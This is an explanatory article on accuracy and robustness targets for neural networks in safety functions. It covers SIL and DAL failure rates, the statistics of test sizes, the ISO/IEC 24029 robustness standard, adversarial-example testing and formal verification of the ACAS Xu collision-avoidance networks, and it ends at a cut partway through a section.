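# Accuracy and Robustness Targets, Reference Datasets and Development Practice for Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

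## What a specification for a neural network in a safety function must contain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Such networks recognise people in camera images, locate runways from the air and grade photographs of the retina for disease. A wrong output in these uses can injure or kill somebody, so someone has to decide beforehand how good the network must be and what evidence will show whether it is good enough. A specification records those decisions. Engineers have written specifications for safety-related electronics and software for decades, under standards based on the assumption that people wrote the software line by line. Regulators and standards committees are still working out what should replace that assumption.

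For example, a factory might have a robot arm that works behind a painted line. An overhead camera captures images of the area, and a neural network checks each one for people. When the network detects someone inside the line, a relay cuts the power to the arm.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

Stopping the arm is a safety function. The British workplace-safety regulator HSE uses the term for a system's ability to prevent a hazard from starting, or to detect its onset and then end it, reach a safe state or limit the consequences. The safety-related system includes everything the function needs, even the power supply. In the factory, it includes the lens, processor, relay and brake as well as the network, so a dirty lens can make the function fail even if the network is perfect.

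Safety integrity is the probability that the system performs its function satisfactorily, under all stated conditions, for a stated period. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, divides it into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The unit depends on how often the function has to act. An emergency shutdown in a chemical plant may have to act less than once a year; engineers call this low-demand mode and state the probability that the function fails when needed. For a function that acts more often, or all the time, they state dangerous failures per hour. The software vendor itemis gives both scales:

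| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

There is no SIL 0. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* notes that even the least demanding safety function must have no more than one dangerous failure in ten demands, or one in 100,000 hours.

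The hourly scale applies to the robot camera because people cross the painted line many times a day. If the risk analysis calls for SIL 2, the safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If people enter ten times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the whole chain must miss fewer than one entry in ten million. Developers of image recognition commonly report accuracy in per cent, with perhaps one decimal place, which is too coarse to express this target.

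Carmakers use a comparable scale called ASIL, and aviation grades software by design assurance level (DAL). The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ties each class of failure to an average probability per flight hour. According to *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, DO-178C, the guidance document for airborne software, maps the same classes to DAL A through E. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The counts in the last column come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

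| Worst effect of failure | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | DAL | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
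| No safety effect | no requirement | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA still uses these values because aircraft built to them have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not regard them as sufficient and also requires that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe.

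Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that IEC 61508 contains no explicit requirement for software to meet these rates. The rates concern random failures, such as a relay wearing out. The standard classes software failures as systematic, meaning that a design mistake produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. For software, the integrity level sets how rigorous the development must be, as the objectives do in aviation.

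Ladkin does not fully endorse the distinction, and it is awkward for neural networks. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, explain how a deterministic program can have a failure probability. The same inputs always make it fail, but how often those inputs occur in real use is a matter of chance. A trained network fits this description well. Given the same image, it will normally miss the same person every time, and the practical question is how often such images occur.

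### Operating conditions, accuracy, robustness and generalisation

Any claim about how often a network fails depends on the conditions in which it operates. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions under which the system must work. For the robot camera, it would cover the range of lighting, the mounting height, dust, how many people may be present at once, and clothing, including hooded protective suits. Aviation has an older equivalent. The FAA expects equipment to function throughout the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, and in the turbulence, lightning and rain that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. If the manufacturer designed the aircraft for a discrete condition, such as landing in very low visibility, safety analysts must also usually assign a probability of 1 to meeting it. By that logic, a camera maker whose ODD includes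 night shifts could not excuse a high miss rate at night by arguing that few people work then.

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the output is right on data typical of the intended use. An accuracy target means little unless it names the metric. If people are present in 1,000 images and the network finds them in 990, its miss rate is 1 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is the share of empty scenes in which it reports a person. Improving one rate can worsen the other. For example, a network that always reports a person has a miss rate of zero but keeps the robot permanently stopped. The unit matters too. Missing a person in a single image does no harm if the network finds them in the next one, a thirtieth of a second later, but missing them for two seconds may be fatal. A miss rate per image therefore does not specify how well the safety function must perform.

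Robustness is the ability to maintain that performance when inputs are disturbed, rare or unusual, such as when there is a smear on the lens, a flickering lamp or a worker carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Engineers call a defined disturbance a perturbation. A robustness requirement must specify the perturbation, its size and the tolerable loss of accuracy. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 distinguishes formal subtypes of robustness.

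Generalisation is how well performance on the development data carries over to new data from the same domain. Networks that fail to generalise have usually overfitted. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes overfitting as good performance on the training data that does not extend to unseen data. If all the training images came from one factory where everybody wears orange, the network may have learned to detect orange rather than people. It would still score very well on new images from that factory, so developers who test only there will not discover the problem before the network reaches a customer whose workers wear blue.

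### Why conventional software standards fit badly

Conventional safety software is developed in traceable steps. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code for each. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to the lines that implement it, or any line back to the requirement it serves. If the factory used a light beam instead of a camera, the program might contain a rule that opens the relay when the beam has been dark for 20 milliseconds. An assessor can read that rule, check that it is correct, and test it with dark periods shorter and longer than 20 milliseconds.

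Aviation came to depend on this kind of review because testing alone had proved inadequate. The FAA observes that exhaustive tests can completely characterise a simple system, but may be impossible or take too long for a complex one. It therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

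With a neural network, the chain breaks at the step from detailed requirement to code. The developers supplied labelled images instead of a written description of what a person looks like from above, and the training procedure determined the values of millions of parameters. An assessor cannot match any of these parameters to a requirement such as "detect a kneeling person in dark clothing". The program that does the arithmetic is short and may contain no errors even if the network built on it is useless. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, a standard check on conventional software, also loses most of its value, because in a simple network one image runs practically every line.

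Adel and colleagues attribute the difference to machine learning being driven by data, whereas conventional software follows rules. Traditional tests often do not apply, and the data need testing along with the program. The existing standards can still be applied unchanged to the camera, the relay and the code that executes the network, as well as to version control and hazard analysis. They do not adequately cover the network's trained behaviour, and in aviation the work meant to fill this gap is called learning assurance.

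### Targets, data and development practice

A specification must add three kinds of information. One is targets, which state the metric, the threshold it must reach, the parts of the ODD and the perturbations for which it must do so, and the statistical confidence required. Someone has to set the threshold before the test, or it can be lowered to fit a disappointing result.

Data requirements partly replace detailed software requirements. If kneeling workers matter, both the training images and the test images must include them. Adel and colleagues divide the checking of data into two questions, whether the data suits the intended use and whether it is correct. Images from the wrong camera height fail the first check, and mislabelled images fail the second. Adel and colleagues also recommend balancing a training set in which some group is scarce, for instance by oversampling that group. This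 is sensible for training, but an evaluator who wants to estimate the overall failure rate in use needs test data in the proportions of real use, or must reweight the results. The specification should therefore describe the training and test datasets separately.

Development practice covers who does each task, in what order, and what records they keep. This includes how the team splits the data, who may look at the test set, what happens after a failed test, and how much of the evidence the team must renew after retraining. Development practice matters most where the targets are too demanding for tests to confirm.

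### Which of these documents bind

Rules on these matters differ in authority. Laws passed by a legislature rank highest. In the United States, regulations rank next; an agency issues them under powers granted by the legislature, and they are also binding. (A European Union "regulation" is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state.) Standards rank below these. Committees of experts, mostly from industry, write them by consensus, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Guidance ranks lowest and explains how an authority interprets the rules. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats guidance as an interim solution while regulators and committees develop firmer rules.

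The binding US rule for aircraft certification, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations, requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The figure of 10⁻⁹ appears in the FAA circular, which by its own terms lacks the force of law. An applicant may propose another method, and the word "must" in the circular applies only to those who have chosen to follow it. DO-178C has a similar status, since the FAA recognises it as one acceptable route. A manufacturer who departs from these voluntary documents still has to persuade the regulator that the alternative is as good. A standard can have a firmer legal role in the European Union, where those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law once the Official Journal cites it as a harmonised standard.

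### How many tests a target demands

Once somebody has chosen a number, elementary probability gives the smallest test that could support it. Let p be the probability that the function fails in one trial, here one person entering the robot's area. If n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

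(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

Bishop and Povyakalo give the general form, ln(1/α)/n for a confidence level of 1 − α, and note that it is conservative because it lies slightly above the exact bound. For 99 per cent confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

To show a miss rate below 1 in 100, the factory needs 300 entries without a miss. For 1 in 10,000 it needs 30,000, which would take about four months at ten entries an hour, day and night. For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, each trial is an hour of operation, so the factory needs 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, a figure Ladkin also lists. That would take one camera about 3,400 years, or a thousand cameras just under three and a half years if the network stayed unchanged throughout.

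The method has worked in practice for modest targets. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, engineers ran the final version of the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at 99 per cent confidence. The formula requires 4,600. If such a system fails a test, the developers correct the software and begin again from zero. A test plan can instead allow for one failure, but this raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the claim of 1 in 100 would need roughly 475 entries.

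In the classical sense used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which concerns road tests of self-driving cars, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough, although Ladkin explains it in roughly that way. To get such a probability, an assessor needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a degree of belief held before the test. A conservative version requires only a partial belief, for example 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and makes the least favourable assumption about everything else. Evidence of careful development is an obvious candidate for the basis of that initial belief.

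### Correlated frames, unrepresentative tests and hidden subgroups

The derivation assumed independent samples, a condition that is easy to violate with video. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 300 frames of a worker who takes ten seconds to cross the area, but they all show the same person in the same jacket and light. Even if the network finds the worker in every frame, the sample size for testing whether it finds people who enter is 1, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the miss rate. A careless tester could enter n = 300 instead and claim a miss rate below 1 in 100.

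Failures cluster for the same reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how a system's surroundings can move it into a region of inputs where it fails and keep it there. For example, an autonomous vehicle may make a series of consecutive mistakes when driving conditions change suddenly. The paper finds that assuming independent test outcomes is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a claim too optimistic. In certain cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because strongly correlated outcomes can also produce a long run of successes. Nuclear protection software largely avoids the problem because it returns to the same initial state after each demand. Resetting the robot camera would not help because the correlation comes from the scene. Testers can count entries instead of frames,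 and spread them over many people, days and sites.

The test cases must also resemble future use. Suppose the factory records 30,000 daytime entries without a miss and claims a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. In service, one entry in twenty happens at night, when the network misses 1 person in 50. The overall miss rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the claim, even though the arithmetic behind the claim was correct. Ladkin gives an example with an even smaller mismatch. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the test record but occasionally occurs in service, the software fails even though every other input matches.

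Ladkin concludes that past and future inputs must have an identical distribution, and doubts that anyone could show this for an operating system, whose exact sequence of inputs hardly ever repeats. Camera images never repeat exactly either, so a strict reading would rule out statistical testing for them altogether. The calculation requires only that test cases be drawn at random from the same source as future cases, which is a weaker condition but still hard to meet. This gives the ODD a second use, as the description of what testers have to sample from. The sampling assumption is easy to overlook. According to exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels*, the sample sizes in IEC 61508's own annex on statistical testing assume uniformly distributed inputs.

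Bishop and Povyakalo list several conditions from IEC 61508, including a reliable way of detecting failures. In a nuclear plant this is fairly simple, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. For the camera, people have to label the images. If a labeller overlooks the same crouching figure in a dark corner that the network missed, the test counts the miss as a success.

Even a large, independent and representative test can mislead if its only result is an average. In a test of 10,000 entries, for example, 100 might involve a technician kneeling beside the arm to clear a jam. If the network misses 40 of these technicians and 10 of the other 9,900 people, its overall miss rate is 0.5 per cent, which is within a target of 1 per cent. Yet it misses 40 per cent of the kneeling technicians, who are closest to the machine and least able to jump clear.

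Finding no misses in a small group is weak evidence as well. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the 3/n rule to subgroups of patients, each with its own n. If the test includes only 30 kneeling technicians and the network finds them all, the upper bound on its miss rate for them is still about 10 per cent, whatever the size of the whole test. If a specification sets a limit of 1 in 100 for each of ten such groups, it must require 300 independent cases in each and name the groups before anyone collects the data.

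## ISO/IEC 24029: the international standard for testing robustness

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on testing whether a neural network keeps its performance when conditions change. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, write it through their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence. The series covers all kinds of neural networks, from speech recognition to driving. It is not specific to safety functions, but it is a natural starting point for them. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) collected 886 published and draft standards for a research project on safety-critical AI and chose the first two parts of this series for detailed study.

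### The three parts and their status

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements. It sorts the available methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on datasets and compare it with a target. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement, so a second assessor may not get the same result. Evaluators usually need to combine methods because each covers only part of robustness.

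Part 1 also sets out a workflow in which the evaluators state the robustness goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it and decide whether the network has met the goals. If not, they return to an earlier step, where they may add goals, plan new tests or change the metrics. Changing the metrics is risky in a safety function, since a team whose network has failed could look for a metric on which it passes.

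ISO/IEC published Part 2, on formal methods, in August 2023 as a full international standard with requirements. An analyst who follows it describes the network as a mathematical function, states precisely which property to check, and runs a tool that proves the property, finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion.

Part 3 covers statistical methods, which are the most common. ISO/IEC circulated it as a draft international standard in December 2025, and the ballot closed on 28 April 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a draft and showed no revision of Part 1 under way. Work on Part 3 had been slow. Filip (2024) told the subcommittee in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* that the Part 3 project had cancelled two meetings for lack of contributions and needed more experts. Filip also listed the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks as a gap, which a proposed Part 5 might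 fill.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Part 1 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so Parts 2 and 3 offer four narrower properties.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The robot camera from the previous section is stable under dimming if it still reports a person after the light drops by a fifth. Under the standard, an analyst can check whether the output stays constant within a given range of changes, or find how large that range can become before the output changes. In Part 2, a stability criterion must hold throughout the stated domain, so passing on every image in a test set is not enough to satisfy it.

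A network that reports an empty scene whatever the camera records is stable but useless. ISO/IEC 24029-1 states that a system can be stable without being robust, or robust without being stable, but it treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness because stability makes the output more predictable.

Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the input changes. It suits networks that produce a quantity. If the camera also estimated the distance between a worker and the arm, the estimate should change when the worker moves, but a small smear on the lens should not shift it by a metre. A sensitivity requirement would set the permitted shift. According to a note on the definition in ISO/IEC's Part 2, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. This contradicts the definition and is presumably a slip.

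Relevance concerns which parts of the input most influence the output. Suppose the camera correctly reports a person, but the analysis shows that the decision depended on a yellow safety sign that was in every training image with people. The report was correct, but relying on the sign will fail elsewhere. ISO/IEC warns in the Part 3 draft that such an analysis is valid for only one input at a time and that a human has to interpret it, so generalising from a few cases amplifies the interpreter's bias. A pass mark for relevance seems hard to set.

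Reachability concerns whether a system controlled by the network can enter a given set of states, such as the arm moving while somebody stands within its reach. The test cases are sequences, because each action changes the network's next input. The draft recommends statistical testing of reachability only when the output has few dimensions and the evaluators can run enough sequences, since a sample can easily miss a rare chain of events that ends in a collision.

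### Disturbances inside and outside the domain

Part 3 separates in-domain robustness from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background voices, a poor microphone and borrowed English words are in-domain, while Austrian German is out of domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian German shows users what would happen if they used it in Austria, without implying that the makers designed it for use there.

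Inputs can also be OOD as a group even when each one is familiar. If the makers assumed equal numbers of men and women but 80 per cent of a customer's callers are men, overall performance may change even though no individual voice is unusual. The factory camera that worked well by day and badly by night had the same problem.

For a safety function, the boundary of the operational design domain determines what the manufacturer has to achieve. If the domain includes fog, the network must work in fog. Otherwise, the system may detect fog and stop the arm or call an operator. The draft accepts such organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, and the evaluators then test how reliably the system recognises that it has left its domain.

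### How the draft measures robustness

The simplest method in Part 3 is to measure the drop in performance from normal to disturbed conditions. Evaluators assemble a dataset for each condition, apply the same metric to both and subtract. The normal set must represent the intended use, and the main difference between the two sets must be the disturbance under test. If all the foggy images came from a different site, for example, the drop would reflect both the fog and the change of site.

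ISO/IEC requires a metric appropriate to the task and refers evaluators of classifiers to its *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213. A draft that ISO/IEC registered in May 2026 will replace TS 4213 and extend the guidance to regression (predicting a quantity), clustering and recommendation.

Before the assessment, the evaluators must choose the largest tolerable drop in performance, based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. The network counts as robust to a disturbance if the measured drop is below this threshold. A limit on the error rate is still needed, because a less accurate network can have a smaller drop. Under a two-point limit, a detector that finds 80 per cent of people in clear air and 79 per cent in fog would pass, while one that falls from 99.9 to 97.5 per cent would fail.

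Developers can use another method when they understand a disturbance well enough to simulate it. They alter an ordinary input and check whether the output responds as it should. For text, the draft describes swapping neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors and checking that the answer does not change. For the camera, a program could add artificial glare to each image. The result is the share of test cases that fail, and the evaluators again set the permitted share in advance.

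This method often needs no labelled data, because it compares two outputs of the same network. However, if the network misses a kneeling technician both with and without glare, the case counts as a pass because the output has not changed. A safety assessor would want to know how many of the passes were correct answers.

The remaining method with a pass mark estimates the probability that a random disturbance makes the network violate the property. The evaluators set a critical probability beforehand, and the network passes if the estimate is lower. By the 3/n rule, ordinary sampling needs about three million trials without a violation to show that fewer than one in a million disturbances cause one.

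ISO/IEC points to a technique called multi-level splitting, which reduces the number of trials by approaching the failure in stages. Let the margin be the amount by which the network favours the correct answer over the wrong one, so that a margin below zero is a failure. The evaluators choose a series of falling margins, ending at zero. They sample disturbances, keep those that push the margin below the first level, generate new disturbances near them, and repeat. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the events of falling below each level, and Aₖ is failure, then

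P(failure) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₖ given Aₖ₋₁)

If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six levels, the product of these fractions is 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples per level would take 6,000 runs, although real calculations need more because the new samples resemble the old ones.

The estimate depends on the distribution the evaluators drew the disturbances from. If they perturbed one image of one worker with random noise, a probability of 10⁻⁶ applies only to that image and that noise. They cannot enter it in the IEC 61508 tables as a failure rate in service, because that rate also depends on how often each scene and disturbance occurs. According to the draft, statistical methods give no guarantee, unlike a sound formal proof.

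The draft lists two measures of the network's uncertainty under the same heading. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the possible answers. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network over repeated runs and records how much the answers vary. A network can consistently give high probability to wrong answers, so neither measure is adequate evidence on its own that the camera finds people.

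In Part 3, ISO/IEC recommends two further kinds of method, separability and curvature, only for comparing networks, "not in isolation as an absolute assessment". Separability methods estimate a lower bound on the smallest change that would alter a decision. Curvature methods measure how sharply the surface formed by the network's outputs bends, on the theory that networks with simpler surfaces are more robust. A developer could use them to choose between two candidate cameras, but would need one of the other methods to show that the chosen camera is good enough.

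### A worked example: a detector in fog

Suppose the maker of the robot camera sells a version for an open loading yard where fog is common. The numbers in this example are invented. The evaluators collect three sets of 10,000 independent scenes, one each in clear air, moderate fog and dense fog. In each set, 1,000 scenes contain a person and 9,000 are empty.

| | Clear air | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
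|---|---|---|---|
| People found, out of 1,000 | 990 | 975 | 930 |
| False alarms, out of 9,000 | 90 | 72 | 45 |
| Accuracy (all scenes classified correctly) | 99.00% | 99.03% | 98.85% |
| Sensitivity (people found) | 99.0% | 97.5% | 93.0% |
| Miss rate | 1.0% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

If accuracy may drop by at most two percentage points, the detector passes in both moderate and dense fog. Its accuracy rises slightly in moderate fog because it raises fewer false alarms and empty scenes outnumber the others nine to one. If sensitivity may drop by at most two points, the detector passes in moderate fog, where sensitivity drops by 1.5 points, but fails in dense fog, where it drops by 6. If the miss rate may at most double, the detector fails in both.

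The evaluators could also combine the two kinds of fog into a single category. If nine-tenths of the foggy scenes were moderate and one-tenth dense, the average drop in sensitivity would be 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.95 points, which narrowly passes. With equal shares, it would be 3.75 points, which clearly fails. ISO/IEC recommends that developers describe the intensity of each disturbance and requires them to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, but the developers decide how to divide the domain and only have to justify their division.

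Even the pass in moderate fog is uncertain. With 1,000 people in each set, the standard error of the 1.5-point drop is about 0.6 points, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is about 2.5 points and the data do not rule out a true drop above the two-point limit. If the observed rates stayed the same, the evaluators would need about 3,700 people in each set to bring the bound down to the limit. The detector still passes under the draft's rule, which compares the measured drop with the threshold and does not require a confidence bound. Part 1 is stricter on this point because it includes an appropriate statistical test among the steps for reaching a decision.

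### Deliberate attacks and the cost of resisting them

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration designed to cause an error, unlike a natural disturbance such as fog. ISO/IEC classes resistance to such inputs as in-domain robustness and measures it by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. One of the methods it names, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, calculates how each pixel affects the network's error and shifts all the pixels at once in the directions that increase it. Another, Projected Gradient Descent, takes many smaller steps and usually finds more errors. The measured rate is therefore only a lower limit on the worst case, and a weak attack will make a network look more robust than it is. The draft does not prescribe how strong the attack must be.

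Researchers compare networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a fixed set of strong attacks. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported what was then a record. Their network classified about 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly and about 74 per cent under attack. Networks trained without regard to attacks can exceed 99 per cent on unaltered images but typically fall to around zero under attack.

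The gap on unaltered images suggests that making a network more robust makes it less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). In their example, the data contain one strong clue that is right, say, 95 per cent of the time, and many faint clues that are nearly worthless individually but together give the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. A network trained for accuracy will use the faint clues, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes, and the network then fails almost every time. A network that relies only on the strong clue resists the attack but is right at most 95 per cent of the time.

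Real images need not have this structure. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. The classes were more than twice the permitted perturbation apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images can exist. They attributed the observed trade-off to training methods. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that some attacked images have changed so much that people no longer recognise the original class, and they estimated that human performance also levels off near 90 per cent. The loss of accuracy is thus well established for current training methods, but the case that it is unavoidable is much weaker.

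Requiring adversarial robustness in a safety specification may therefore worsen performance on ordinary inputs. That loss is worth accepting if somebody could tamper with the images or place a printed pattern in front of the camera. In a closed factory where the likely disturbances are dust and steam, the same effort may protect more people if it is spent on making the network robust to them.

### Thresholds without values

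Part 3 requires a threshold, with a written justification, for every robustness test that ends in a verdict. It gives no threshold value, even as an example, and sets no minimum number of test cases or confidence level. Normally the developers define the threshold at inception, before they build anything. If they do not, they must define it during design and development "considering a baseline performance evaluation". They may therefore set the threshold after seeing how well a network performs. The threshold would still precede the formal assessment, but an assessor should ask whether the justification is based on the hazard or on what the network could already do.

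A sceptic can reasonably object that a standard of this kind guarantees little about robustness. One manufacturer could allow a two-point drop in fog and another a twenty-point drop, and both could follow Part 3 correctly. A buyer told only that a camera "meets ISO/IEC 24029-3" would know that somebody had chosen and documented a limit, but not what it was. Part 1's example of a well-defined goal asks for robustness to unfamiliar inputs from the same domain and refers to a list of metrics, but even this example includes no threshold. Filip said that a key issue for the committee's work was the need for verifiable requirements that could support regulation.

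The reply is that no committee could choose one threshold for every network. ISO/IEC calls robustness evaluation "case-specific", because organisations and situations need different goals and metrics. A six-point drop may be tolerable if a light curtain also stops the arm, and unacceptable if the camera is the only protection. The fog test would be pointless in a heated indoor hall.

This reply is convincing for the threshold, but it does not justify the other omissions. The standard could require the upper confidence bound to lie below the threshold, and require someone other than the developer to approve the threshold, which Part 1 mentions only as a possibility. Both rules would work equally well for cameras, speech recognisers and medical scans. IEC 61508 also leaves the risk analysis to the application, but it attaches a failure rate to the integrity level that the analysis produces.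 ISO/IEC 24029 has no comparable link between the severity of a failure and the performance a network must keep, so a regulator, an industry standard or the manufacturer has to provide one.

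## ACAS Xu: an aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof

Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers every input in a region rather than just a sample of them. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder.

### From a table to 45 networks

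The original ACAS Xu design uses a large table of scores instead of a neural network. Its designers treated an encounter as a sequence of decisions and computed the scores with dynamic programming, an optimisation method, aiming to avoid both collisions and needless alerts. Seven variables describe the situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each situation, the table scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

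The table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Older avionics can hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a network to reproduce the table. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change the advice. With an ordinary training objective, the network matched only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories. An objective that penalised errors likely to change the ranking raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across all situations in the table, including the many that need no turn, the network's advice differed from the table's in about 2 per cent.

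This network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and about 11,000 parameters, and the aircraft runs only the one that applies.

Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table in ten million simulated encounters. The first set of 45 networks had a near mid-air collision in 1.85 of every 10,000 encounters, about a quarter more than the table's 1.47. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45, practically the same as the table's. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent for the table. Simulation therefore revealed a serious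 defect, but Julian and colleagues acknowledged that it could not guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

Each unit in these networks adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. If an analyst knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers handle easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of activity, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers succeed when they can rule out most of the patterns without checking each one.

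An invented network with one input, x, and two hidden units, a and b, is small enough to verify by hand:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1.

The verifier first encodes the problem as constraints: the three equations, the range of x, and the opposite of the requirement, y > 1.5. Any x that satisfies all of these is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds.

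Next it calculates bounds. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which does not rule out a violation. The bound is loose because a and b are bounded separately, even though a reaches 1 only at x = 1 and b only at x = −1.

The verifier then splits the problem on the first unit. If the unit is active, x is at least 0, so a = x and b = 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1. If the unit is inactive, x is at most 0, so a = 0 and b = −x. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y > 1.5, which proves the property. One split was enough because fixing the first unit's state also fixed the second's.

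If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the active branch would require y = x > 0.8, which x = 0.9 satisfies. The verifier would return 0.9 as a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it by running the network on it.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts from trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair it. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

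Most of the best newer tools rely on tighter bounds. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which proves the original property without any split.

### What Reluplex proved about the networks

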